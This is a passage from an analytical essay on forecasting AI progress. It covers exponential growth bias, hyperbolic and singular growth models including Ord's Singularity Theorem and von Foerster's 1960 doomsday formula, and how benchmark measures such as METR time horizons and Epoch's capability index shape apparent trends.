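Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. That is a much larger claim, and task lengths in software cannot confirm it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and other forecasters, has also found that its expert panels underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks. That doesn't show that the experts assumed linear progress. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially. The experts may have underestimated how quickly companies would add computing power, which would be a case of exponential growth bias. They may also have missed a new training method, which a better understanding of compounding wouldn't have helped them foresee.

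Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, by expecting more acceleration than had occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving faster and faster. When its authors later compared it with what had happened so far, they judged that progress was slower than they had predicted.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved later, to August 2028. Forecasters with exponential growth bias project an exponential as a straight line, so they have to keep moving their dates earlier, as the hourly observer did. If most Metaculus forecasters had this bias, the median should have moved earlier, not later. But a single question can shift for other reasons, including a change in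 who is answering it.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* notes that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That date is close, and the forecast now looks too early, because by Anthropic's own account in June 2026, Claude was still much worse than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing. Yet a forecast about task length by Schrittwieser, who worked at Anthropic, turned out too cautious, so an organisation can be right about a measured trend and still be too optimistic about what it will bring.

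Growth can be exponential and still reach a predicted level late. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every four months, but it doubles every five. After two years she expects it to be 64 times as large, but it is only 28 times as large. Her forecast is more than twice too high even though she was right that growth was exponential. The error looks smaller when measured in time, since the quantity reaches 64 times its starting level after 30 months instead of 24. AI progress could therefore fall well behind *AI 2027* and still be exponential and very fast.

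It is also hard to collect a fair sample of forecasts. People who think a technology is impossible or unimportant rarely publish a date for it, so published predictions probably lean towards early dates. Newspaper commentary may lean the other way, since a writer can call an industry stalled without predicting a date. Anyone who wants to show that people in general underestimate or overestimate AI can find plenty of examples.

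Several groups of forecasters underestimated what AI systems would score on particular tests. Several others, including people who study exponential growth for a living, predicted too early that AI would gain general abilities and take over research. This record doesn't support the claim that forecasters underestimate AI because they think linearly. The direction of their errors may depend more on what they were forecasting than on how well they understand compounding.

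### The opposite error

It is also a mistake to assume that exponential growth will continue when it won't. The pandemic, Schrittwieser's example, shows both errors within a few weeks. At the end of March 2020 the United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases, and according to Lammers and colleagues, cases had been doubling every three days. If that had continued, there would have been 6.4 million cases by the middle of April and about 205 million by the end of the month, and everyone in the country would have had the virus two days later.

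The actual count at the end of April was a little over a million. A linear projection of 41,000 new cases a day, the last day's gain at that doubling rate, would have given about 1.4 million. Linear extrapolation was therefore dangerously wrong for most of March but more accurate than exponential extrapolation in April. The curve bent partly because people stayed at home, and many did so because of warnings about exponential growth, which were right even though the case counts they projected were never reached.

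Every epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, acknowledge that most or all of the processes researchers use as examples of exponential growth have a similar limit, and that an S-shaped curve may describe them better in the long run. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers suggested in 2013 that people may be reasonable to expect exponential growth to slow down, because so much of it does. On that view, the participants in the 1975 study applied a sensible rule from everyday life to an artificial series that didn't slow down.

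This is a good objection, but it doesn't explain all of the results. Americans who guessed the case numbers for the previous five days also gave numbers that rose in nearly a straight line, and they had no reason to allow for a future slowdown. The Swiss students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and their estimates were still much too low on average. Some of the bias comes from a real difficulty with multiplication, but it is harder to say how much comes from a sensible expectation of limits.

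Lagerkvist (2023), in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, objects to the common argument that general AI must arrive soon because scientific progress is exponential and a popular chatbot is already close to human level on some tasks. He accepts that progress isn't linear. Breakthroughs come in surges, with years of smaller improvements between them. But nonlinear progress need not be exponential. During a surge, progress looks much like the steep part of an exponential, and people who extrapolate from the middle of one will expect too much.

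Kurzweil agreed that any single method runs out, and predicted that the shrinking of transistors would do so by 2019. But he argued that when one method is exhausted, another takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a longer exponential. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The history of computing in the twentieth century supports him. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because a new method has to arrive at about the time the old one runs out, and the earlier doublings don't guarantee that it will.

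The remedies for exponential growth bias can make this opposite error easier. On a logarithmic chart, extending a line by five years is as easy as extending it by five months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how influential METR's graph has become. The group behind *AI 2027*, for example, has called the underlying benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who rely heavily on one line need to know why it has stayed straight and whether those causes will continue.

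Experiments on how people judge exponential growth can't settle whether AI forecasters misjudge it. Wagenaar and Sagaria could tell that their participants were wrong because they had written the number series themselves. Nobody knows what path AI progress will follow, so accusing someone of linear thinking assumes that progress will be exponential, which is the point in dispute. A sceptic can just as easily accuse her opponent of extending a curve that is about to bend. Both accusations sound plausible because people have often made both mistakes. Settling the dispute would require knowing why capability has been doubling, and whether AI that helps with research will shorten the next doubling or only make up for problems that keep getting harder.

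## Growth that is faster than exponential

The observer in the hourly example could have avoided her mistake by counting doublings. That method works if every doubling takes the same amount of time. If AI that helps with research shortens the next doubling time, an exponential forecaster will also expect too little, for much the same reason. A linear forecaster assumes that the yearly gain is constant when it is rising, and in this case an exponential forecaster makes the same mistake about the yearly percentage gain.

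### The growth equation

Economists who model such processes usually make the speed of progress depend on a power of the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, t is time, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent, which Ord calls r. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. At p = 0, a system that is twice as capable improves no faster than before. At p = 1 it improves twice as fast, and at p = 2 four times as fast. If A₀ is the starting level and e is the constant 2.718..., the solutions are:

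- p = 0, linear growth: A(t) = A₀ + kt
- p = 1, exponential growth: A(t) = A₀ · e^(kt)
- p = 2, hyperbolic growth: A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t), which becomes infinite when t = 1/(kA₀)

Suppose three systems start at 1 and all begin by improving at a rate of 0.25 a year:

| Year | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
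| 3.9 | 1.98 | 2.65 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year, a measurement would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to distinguish linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. Three years later, the linear system has doubled, the exponential one has nearly tripled, and the third has grown too large to plot.

Growth is singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date in the model, and mathematicians call that date a singularity. Futurists use the word more loosely, for a moment when technology transforms human life. In this equation, every exponent p above 1 leads to a singularity, because each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, and times that shrink by a fixed proportion add up to a finite total.

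At p = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, but at p = 1.1 it takes only about 7% less time. A system with p = 1.1 and the same starting conditions as those in the table would take 40 years to reach infinity. The total can still be large well before then. After 20 years it would be 1,024, compared with 148 for exponential growth. Whether p is above 1 for AI research depends mainly on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

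### Infinity in four years

The best-known argument for a singularity in AI uses the speed of computers. For decades this speed doubled about every two years, because engineers kept designing better chips. Now suppose that AI systems as good as those engineers take over the work, and that they run on the chips they design. After two years the chips are twice as fast, so the AI engineers think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on:

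2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so in the model computing speed reaches infinity at year 4. The smooth curve through these doublings is 4/(4 − t), which is the p = 2 column of the table.

An observer at year 3 has seen speed double twice, most recently in one year. She avoids a straight-line projection, which would give a speed of 6 at year 4, and assumes another one-year doubling, which gives 8. In the model, speed reaches 8 after only six months. It passes a thousand about a day and a half before year 4 and a million two minutes before.

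She could have noticed that the second doubling took half as long as the first. But two doublings are weak evidence of a pattern, and a forecaster who treats every quick doubling as the start of a singularity will raise many false alarms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, popularised this series in a 1996 essay. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reposted the essay's opening lines, in which Yudkowsky combined the series with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2021. He wrote that speed doubles every two "subjective" years, as experienced by the AI researchers.

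The economist Robin Hanson replied almost at once, in a post to a futurist mailing list, that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the claim about subjective years (Hanson, 1996). The second objection is more damaging, because the series works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought and requires nothing else. Chip designers also have to wait for factories and test results, which don't speed up just because the designers do.

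Yudkowsky later moved away from the simple version. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from the future, sealed so that they passed on no future knowledge, and he doubted that this would speed up chip progress by much. This doesn't refute the series, which is about researchers who themselves run faster rather than people with faster tools. It does suggest that chip design depends on more than computing speed. Yudkowsky now regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier, including the 1996 essay, as "completely obsolete".

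The idea is older than the essay. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a more careful version that includes money. He assumed that the world's computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that they would halve it every two years if AI systems doubled the size of their community. Meanwhile, someone spends a fixed sum each year on adding more AI researchers. If c is the size of the research community, x the computing power that a dollar buys, R the yearly spending and a = 0.173 (the value that gives a four-year halving), then:

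- dc/dt = Rx: the community grows faster when a dollar buys more computing
- d(ln x)/dt = ac: computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger

Both c and x start at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

At R = 1, the budget can buy a second research community in a year at the starting prices, and the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

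Solomonoff expected that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain would cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year on them corresponds to the 11-year case. He didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid. But he thought a research community a hundred times larger was very likely within those 11 years. To convey what that would be like, he asked the reader to imagine the previous century's advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, all arriving in a single year.

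Ord takes a similar view of infinities, and isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real one. A hyperbola can still be a good model for part of the growth, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve. Because a hyperbola climbs so steeply near the end, it might describe an enormous range of capability even if it held only briefly.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

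In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, anything faster than exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that gives the speed of progress at level A. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, growth is singular. If it has no limit, the system never reaches infinity, however steep the curve becomes.

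If the level A grows at the rate f(A) = A², it becomes infinite in a finite time, whereas with f(A) = A log A it stays finite at every date but still overtakes every exponential. Under the second rule, the level is squared in each period of a fixed length. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. The first period contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero.

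This rule could describe a research community of AI systems. Let A be the number of AI researchers. If each worked equally well regardless of the community's size, the speed of progress would be proportional to A and growth would be exponential. If each also benefited slightly from having more colleagues, in proportion to the logarithm of their number, the speed would be proportional to A log A. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

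The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², makes growth singular again, while a small tendency for ideas to get harder to find makes it slower than exponential. AI systems don't improve continuously. If they did, Ord would consider this in-between growth little more than a curiosity.

### Why real loops can't easily reach infinity

A differential equation assumes that every tiny improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up the sound from its own loudspeaker, the howl builds in steps, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. Ord calculates that with the microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and people often don't hear the steps. In AI development, each cycle of feedback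 can take months or years.

To model growth in steps, one adds the improvement once per generation. If the improvement is A², the rule is:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Here is what happens to a system that starts at 1, if every generation takes a year:

| Generation | Level at the end | Growth during the generation | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
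| 3 | 42 | 7 times | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 times | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807 times | 1.1 months |

The sixth generation raises the level to about 10.7 trillion. The level stays finite after any number of years, because each generation adds a finite amount and only a finite number of generations fit into a given time. The continuous equation with the same f(A) = A² and the same starting level reaches infinity after one year, when the system that improves in steps has only reached 2.

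The table also shows that a shrinking doubling time isn't enough to tell whether growth is approaching a singularity. The doubling time falls from a year to about a month in five generations and keeps falling towards zero, as it would before a singularity, even though every generation takes a year. The doubling time depends on both how long a generation takes and how much it adds, but only the length of the generations matters for whether there is a singularity.

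Ord proves this in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. In a process that improves in steps, growth is singular if and only if both of these are true:

1. The generation times, added together without end, have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on for ever.
2. Capability eventually passes every level, given enough generations.

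If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If capability never passes some ceiling, it stays finite even after infinitely many generations. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many generations happen before some date, and capability passes every level by then.

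Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions, since its generation times add up to four years and speed doubles with each generation. Speed would still reach infinity at year 4 if each generation added only a fixed amount to it, as long as generation times kept halving.

Generation times can also shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. As Ord recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require chips to improve exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years, the hundredth runs 100² times as fast as the first, the thousandth 1,000² times as fast, and so on. The generation times then add up to about 3.3 years, so the model has a singularity. But if the hundredth generation is only 100 times as fast as the first, and the thousandth 1,000 times, the generation times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, which have no finite sum. The model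 then gets through 83 generations in ten years and more than 12,000 in twenty, which is ordinary exponential growth in calendar time.

Growth that reaches a singularity is not necessarily faster in practice than growth that doesn't. Ord gives two examples. In the first, the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, in years, and each generation multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two years, a number with 620 digits. This system never has a singularity. In the second, the generation times shrink very slightly faster (as 1/n^1.01 for generation n), and the level rises by 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. This system does reach a singularity, but only after about a hundred years. One year before then, the level has risen by only about 460, over 10^200 generations, which is more than any physical process could go through. The theorem can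 be used to work out which idealised curves reach infinity, but it is a poor guide to which system would be more alarming to live with.

The Zeno condition is very hard for a real system to meet. Generation times would have to fall below a day, a second and a billionth of a second, with no lower limit, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely to be possible. He thinks an intelligence explosion that outpaces exponential growth would most likely not head for a singularity.

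### What rising growth rates reveal

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth projects 30% a month from then on, and expects the measure to reach about 18 times its starting level by the end of the year. If the rate instead keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure will reach about 310 times that level.

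Someone who has just learned about hyperbolic growth can make the opposite mistake. Ord, who uses these growth rates as his example, points out that recent economic models would lead a reader to call any such pattern hyperbolic. But if the pattern continues, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and this curve never becomes infinite. An analyst who fitted dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the measure, to the growth rates at months 1 and 3 would get an exponent of about 3.7. She would then predict a singularity a little over a month after month 3, when the measure would be only about 2.4 times its starting level.

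Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would have assumed an equation in which every acceleration leads to a singularity. Ord shows that without such an assumption, no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth, because it also depends on how the system behaves at every higher level. If measurements show progress speeding up more than in proportion to capability, he considers that only limited evidence for an explosion. Near the boundary between singular and non-singular growth, small differences in the curve lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

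He therefore suggests tracking generation times, and says it may be good policy to require the leading AI companies to report them. Generation times would show whether the loop is getting shorter, which capability scores can't show. He also warns against being reassured by his theorem. If AI made research ten times as fast and research then stayed at that speed, the curve would keep its old shape, but the world would still have to deal with ten years of progress, at the old pace, every year.

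### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Ed Felten, who compared the intelligence explosion to a savings account, also rejects a literal singularity. His CITP post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* goes further than Ord and claims that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment below the post. He wrote that the world's population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano expected growth rates to stop rising eventually, but thought most people would call it a singularity if the rates first rose far above today's.

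Christiano is right about the history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That makes p equal to 2, so the curve goes to infinity on a specific date. Three researchers at the University of Illinois had calculated that date before Kremer's work.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, started from the usual model of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly does worse as their number rises, and the population levels off. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they can communicate. People form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one, so that population growth speeds up as the population rises. To test this, they collected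 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01. The formula's values typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7%, although the period included several technological revolutions. At t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero. Responding to fears of famine, the article said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

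UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni article from the same university, describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek and points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The statistical uncertainty was five and a half years in either direction, so the exact day was never a serious prediction. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) takes the serious point to be that the doubling time was falling towards zero, so some fundamental change had to come first. On this curve, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, as in Yudkowsky's series:

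| Year | Population according to the formula | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 34 years |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 17 years |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 8.5 years |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 3.5 years |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 11 months |

When the day came, a little over eight billion people were alive. Even with the date moved to 2032, the end of the margin of error, the formula predicts a current population of more than 30 billion.

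Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was ahead of the formula's forecast in 1994, halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday. But by then the formula implied a growth rate of 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. The population had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s, and this early lead hid the slowdown for decades. Someone who checked only the population level in 1994 would have thought the forecast was on course, even though it had already failed to predict the growth rate.

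An exponential forecast would have done much better over the 66 years after 1960, even though the hyperbola had fitted the previous two thousand years well. Holding the formula's 1960 growth rate of about 1.5% a year constant gives a population of about 7.5 billion in late 2026. That is close to the truth, though partly by luck, since actual growth was faster than this at first and slower later.

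Von Foerster and colleagues supported their forecast by calculating that, with the same formula and the evidence of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The increasingly close agreement between these forecasts shows that the same process had been at work for centuries, but it can't show that the process will continue.

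Scott Alexander explains in *1960* (2019) that more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth began to slow around the 1960s. Technology kept improving and could have supported faster growth, but families in richer countries, and later in many poorer ones, chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed something similar as a remedy. They wanted society to control its population by bringing the average family down to just over two children, but they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult.

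Even if people had gone on having large families, the formula could not have held all the way to the singularity. By 2025 it required the population to double in 11 months. If every woman on Earth had given birth to one child in that time, the population would have grown by only about half. Human generations have a minimum length, so Ord's theorem rules out a singularity in population however many children people choose to have. The formula also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

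These two failures have different implications for AI. The limit set by the length of a generation was certain to stop hyperbolic population growth eventually, but only at a population far larger than eight billion. A similar limit will stop any hyperbolic growth in AI. Population growth actually slowed much earlier, when one link in the feedback loop weakened, and the population figures up to 1958 showed no sign of this. A sceptic can fairly cite the 1960 forecast against anyone who fits a hyperbola to AI progress to predict a date. The forecast's failure is weaker evidence against the idea that feedback can produce hyperbolic growth for a long time, since population growth was roughly hyperbolic for most of human history.

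Alexander suggests that AI might repair the broken link from technology to people, because it could turn money into researchers. A company with capable AI could spend its income on running more copies, which don't have to grow up first and don't choose how many successors to have. This wouldn't settle how much each additional researcher would discover.

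## Why the shape of the curve depends on the measure

Von Foerster and his colleagues could measure population by counting people, but AI capability has no comparable unit. The growth equation needs a number for the level A, and the same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another. The claim that AI progress is exponential is therefore meaningless without a stated measure.

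The curves usually differ because one measure is the logarithm of the other. If a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its base-2 logarithm goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first series is exponential and the second is linear, but anyone who has one can work out the other.

### Chess ratings

An Elo rating is a number that predicts the results of games. Leaving draws aside, a player who is 400 points ahead of an opponent has odds of ten to one of winning, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program gains 40 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves:

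| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds of winning grow exponentially, doubling about every three years, while the chance of winning flattens out just below 100%. One could describe the same games as steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau, depending on the measure.

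Ord explains that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's "strength", and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. He thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential. This weakens Felten's argument that exponentially better computers produced only linear gains in chess, because those gains are exponential when measured in odds.

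But odds aren't the only correct measure of chess ability either. In the August 2026 essay *General capability*, Gregory Lewis points out that the best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played. Few people would conclude that the programs are infinitely better at chess. They win mostly because they don't make clear mistakes, and partly because they find superhuman moves.

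### Two pictures of the same models

The two best-known measures of AI progress differ in much the same way. This table combines time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI listed them in September 2026:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
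| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon more than tripled and the index rose five points. Across the whole table, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a little under four points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen "linearly" by 14 points a year since September 2024. A steady number of points a year and a steady doubling time can describe the same progress.

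Epoch chose the index's zero and units, so the 3% rise between the last two models doesn't show that the improvement was small. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale before Epoch changed the score to 150. Only differences between scores could be meaningful, and even those depend on an assumption.

Epoch needs that assumption because each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Epoch's method, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and then finds the values that best fit this equation:

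score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use release dates. But the logistic curve determines how much capability each gain in score represents, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well.

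METR uses nearly the same equation. If h is a model's time horizon and t is the time a task takes a skilled person, the chance of success is σ(α(log h − log t)). A model's "ability" in this equation is log h, the logarithm of the time horizon METR publishes. Lewis found that the raw percentage of METR's tasks a model completes rises roughly in line with log h, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. He concludes that the straight ECI line and the steep time-horizon curve show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

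The exponential growth in time horizons is still a real finding, since METR measures the task lengths. But Lewis suggests that it may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with the task's difficulty. Steady gains in a model's ability would then produce exponential gains in its time horizon.

He also argues that time horizons can't be directly proportional to capability. By the estimates he uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 with Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove his point, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more than it had accumulated before. But most people would find it hard to believe that capability grew that much in one update.

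The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the larger collection, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend includes estimates for older models going back to 2019, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The estimates for individual models are also rough. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729, and had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

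AI doesn't appear to have a single doubling time, because the rate varies with the kind of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

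### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested which curves best predict AI progress on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. They included a straight line, a line with a bend, an exponential, a hyperbola, and separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

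A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used results up to June 2024.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. On those three, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

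Epoch attributes the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but within the same few months companies also used more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that accelerated are mostly tests of those subjects.

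On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

"Linear" means something different for each measure here. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line means that the horizons, measured in hours, grow exponentially. An exponential curve means that their logarithm grows exponentially, which is faster still. A reader who saw only that two straight lines fitted best might think that time horizons were growing linearly.

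The two lines also imply a change from one steady speed to another, whereas an intelligence explosion would need the speed to keep rising. Epoch AI's later finding of a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, looks more like a single change of speed, though slow further acceleration would be hard to detect in such noisy data.

Lewis doubts that even the single change is well established. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. These benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones do, so a small improvement in ability produces a larger rise in score. METR's collection has a similar join between very short software tasks and longer ones, and its trend steepens near that join. The two measures may therefore agree only because they share a distortion. WeirdML,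 a single benchmark with no join, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch's.

Epoch's slopes are meant to correct for differences between benchmarks, but the correction is reliable only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the size of any speed-up outside mathematics and programming is still unknown.

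The choice of scale also affects predictions of a slowdown. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (4 February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons themselves rather than to their logarithms. On that scale, a few recent models with long horizons influence the fit far more than all the earlier ones. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which horizons would grow by fewer hours each month, though the paper says a plateau isn't certain.

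An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. METR estimated time horizons of about 2 hours for o3 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which were released on either side of that date, so the curve would level off at roughly 4 to 7 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the day after the paper's date, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours. This is strong evidence against an S-curve with such an early bend, though one model doesn't show that growth will stay exponential.

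### What survives a change of scale

Replacing a measure with its logarithm doesn't change the order of the models or the dates on which they reach a given level. Ord adds that singular growth also remains singular. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. The doubling series that reaches infinity in four years therefore still does so on a logarithmic scale.

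Growth that is faster than exponential on one measure may be only exponential on another. If a level starts at 2 and is squared in each period, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm to base 2 goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is ordinary exponential growth. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether growth is super-exponential if one tracks the level and the other tracks its logarithm.

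A singularity can also result from the choice of measure. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time, but the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. If the system stops making mistakes, the first measure becomes infinite, while the second reaches 100%. Ord compares this with black holes. The equations at first seemed to break down at the outer boundary, and physicists needed decades to show that the problem came from their choice of coordinates.

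METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per mistake. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Even with an endless supply of longer tasks, an infinite horizon would only mean that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the collection. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Growth toward an infinite time horizon would therefore be poor evidence that intelligence was also growing without limit.

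### Is the human range narrow?

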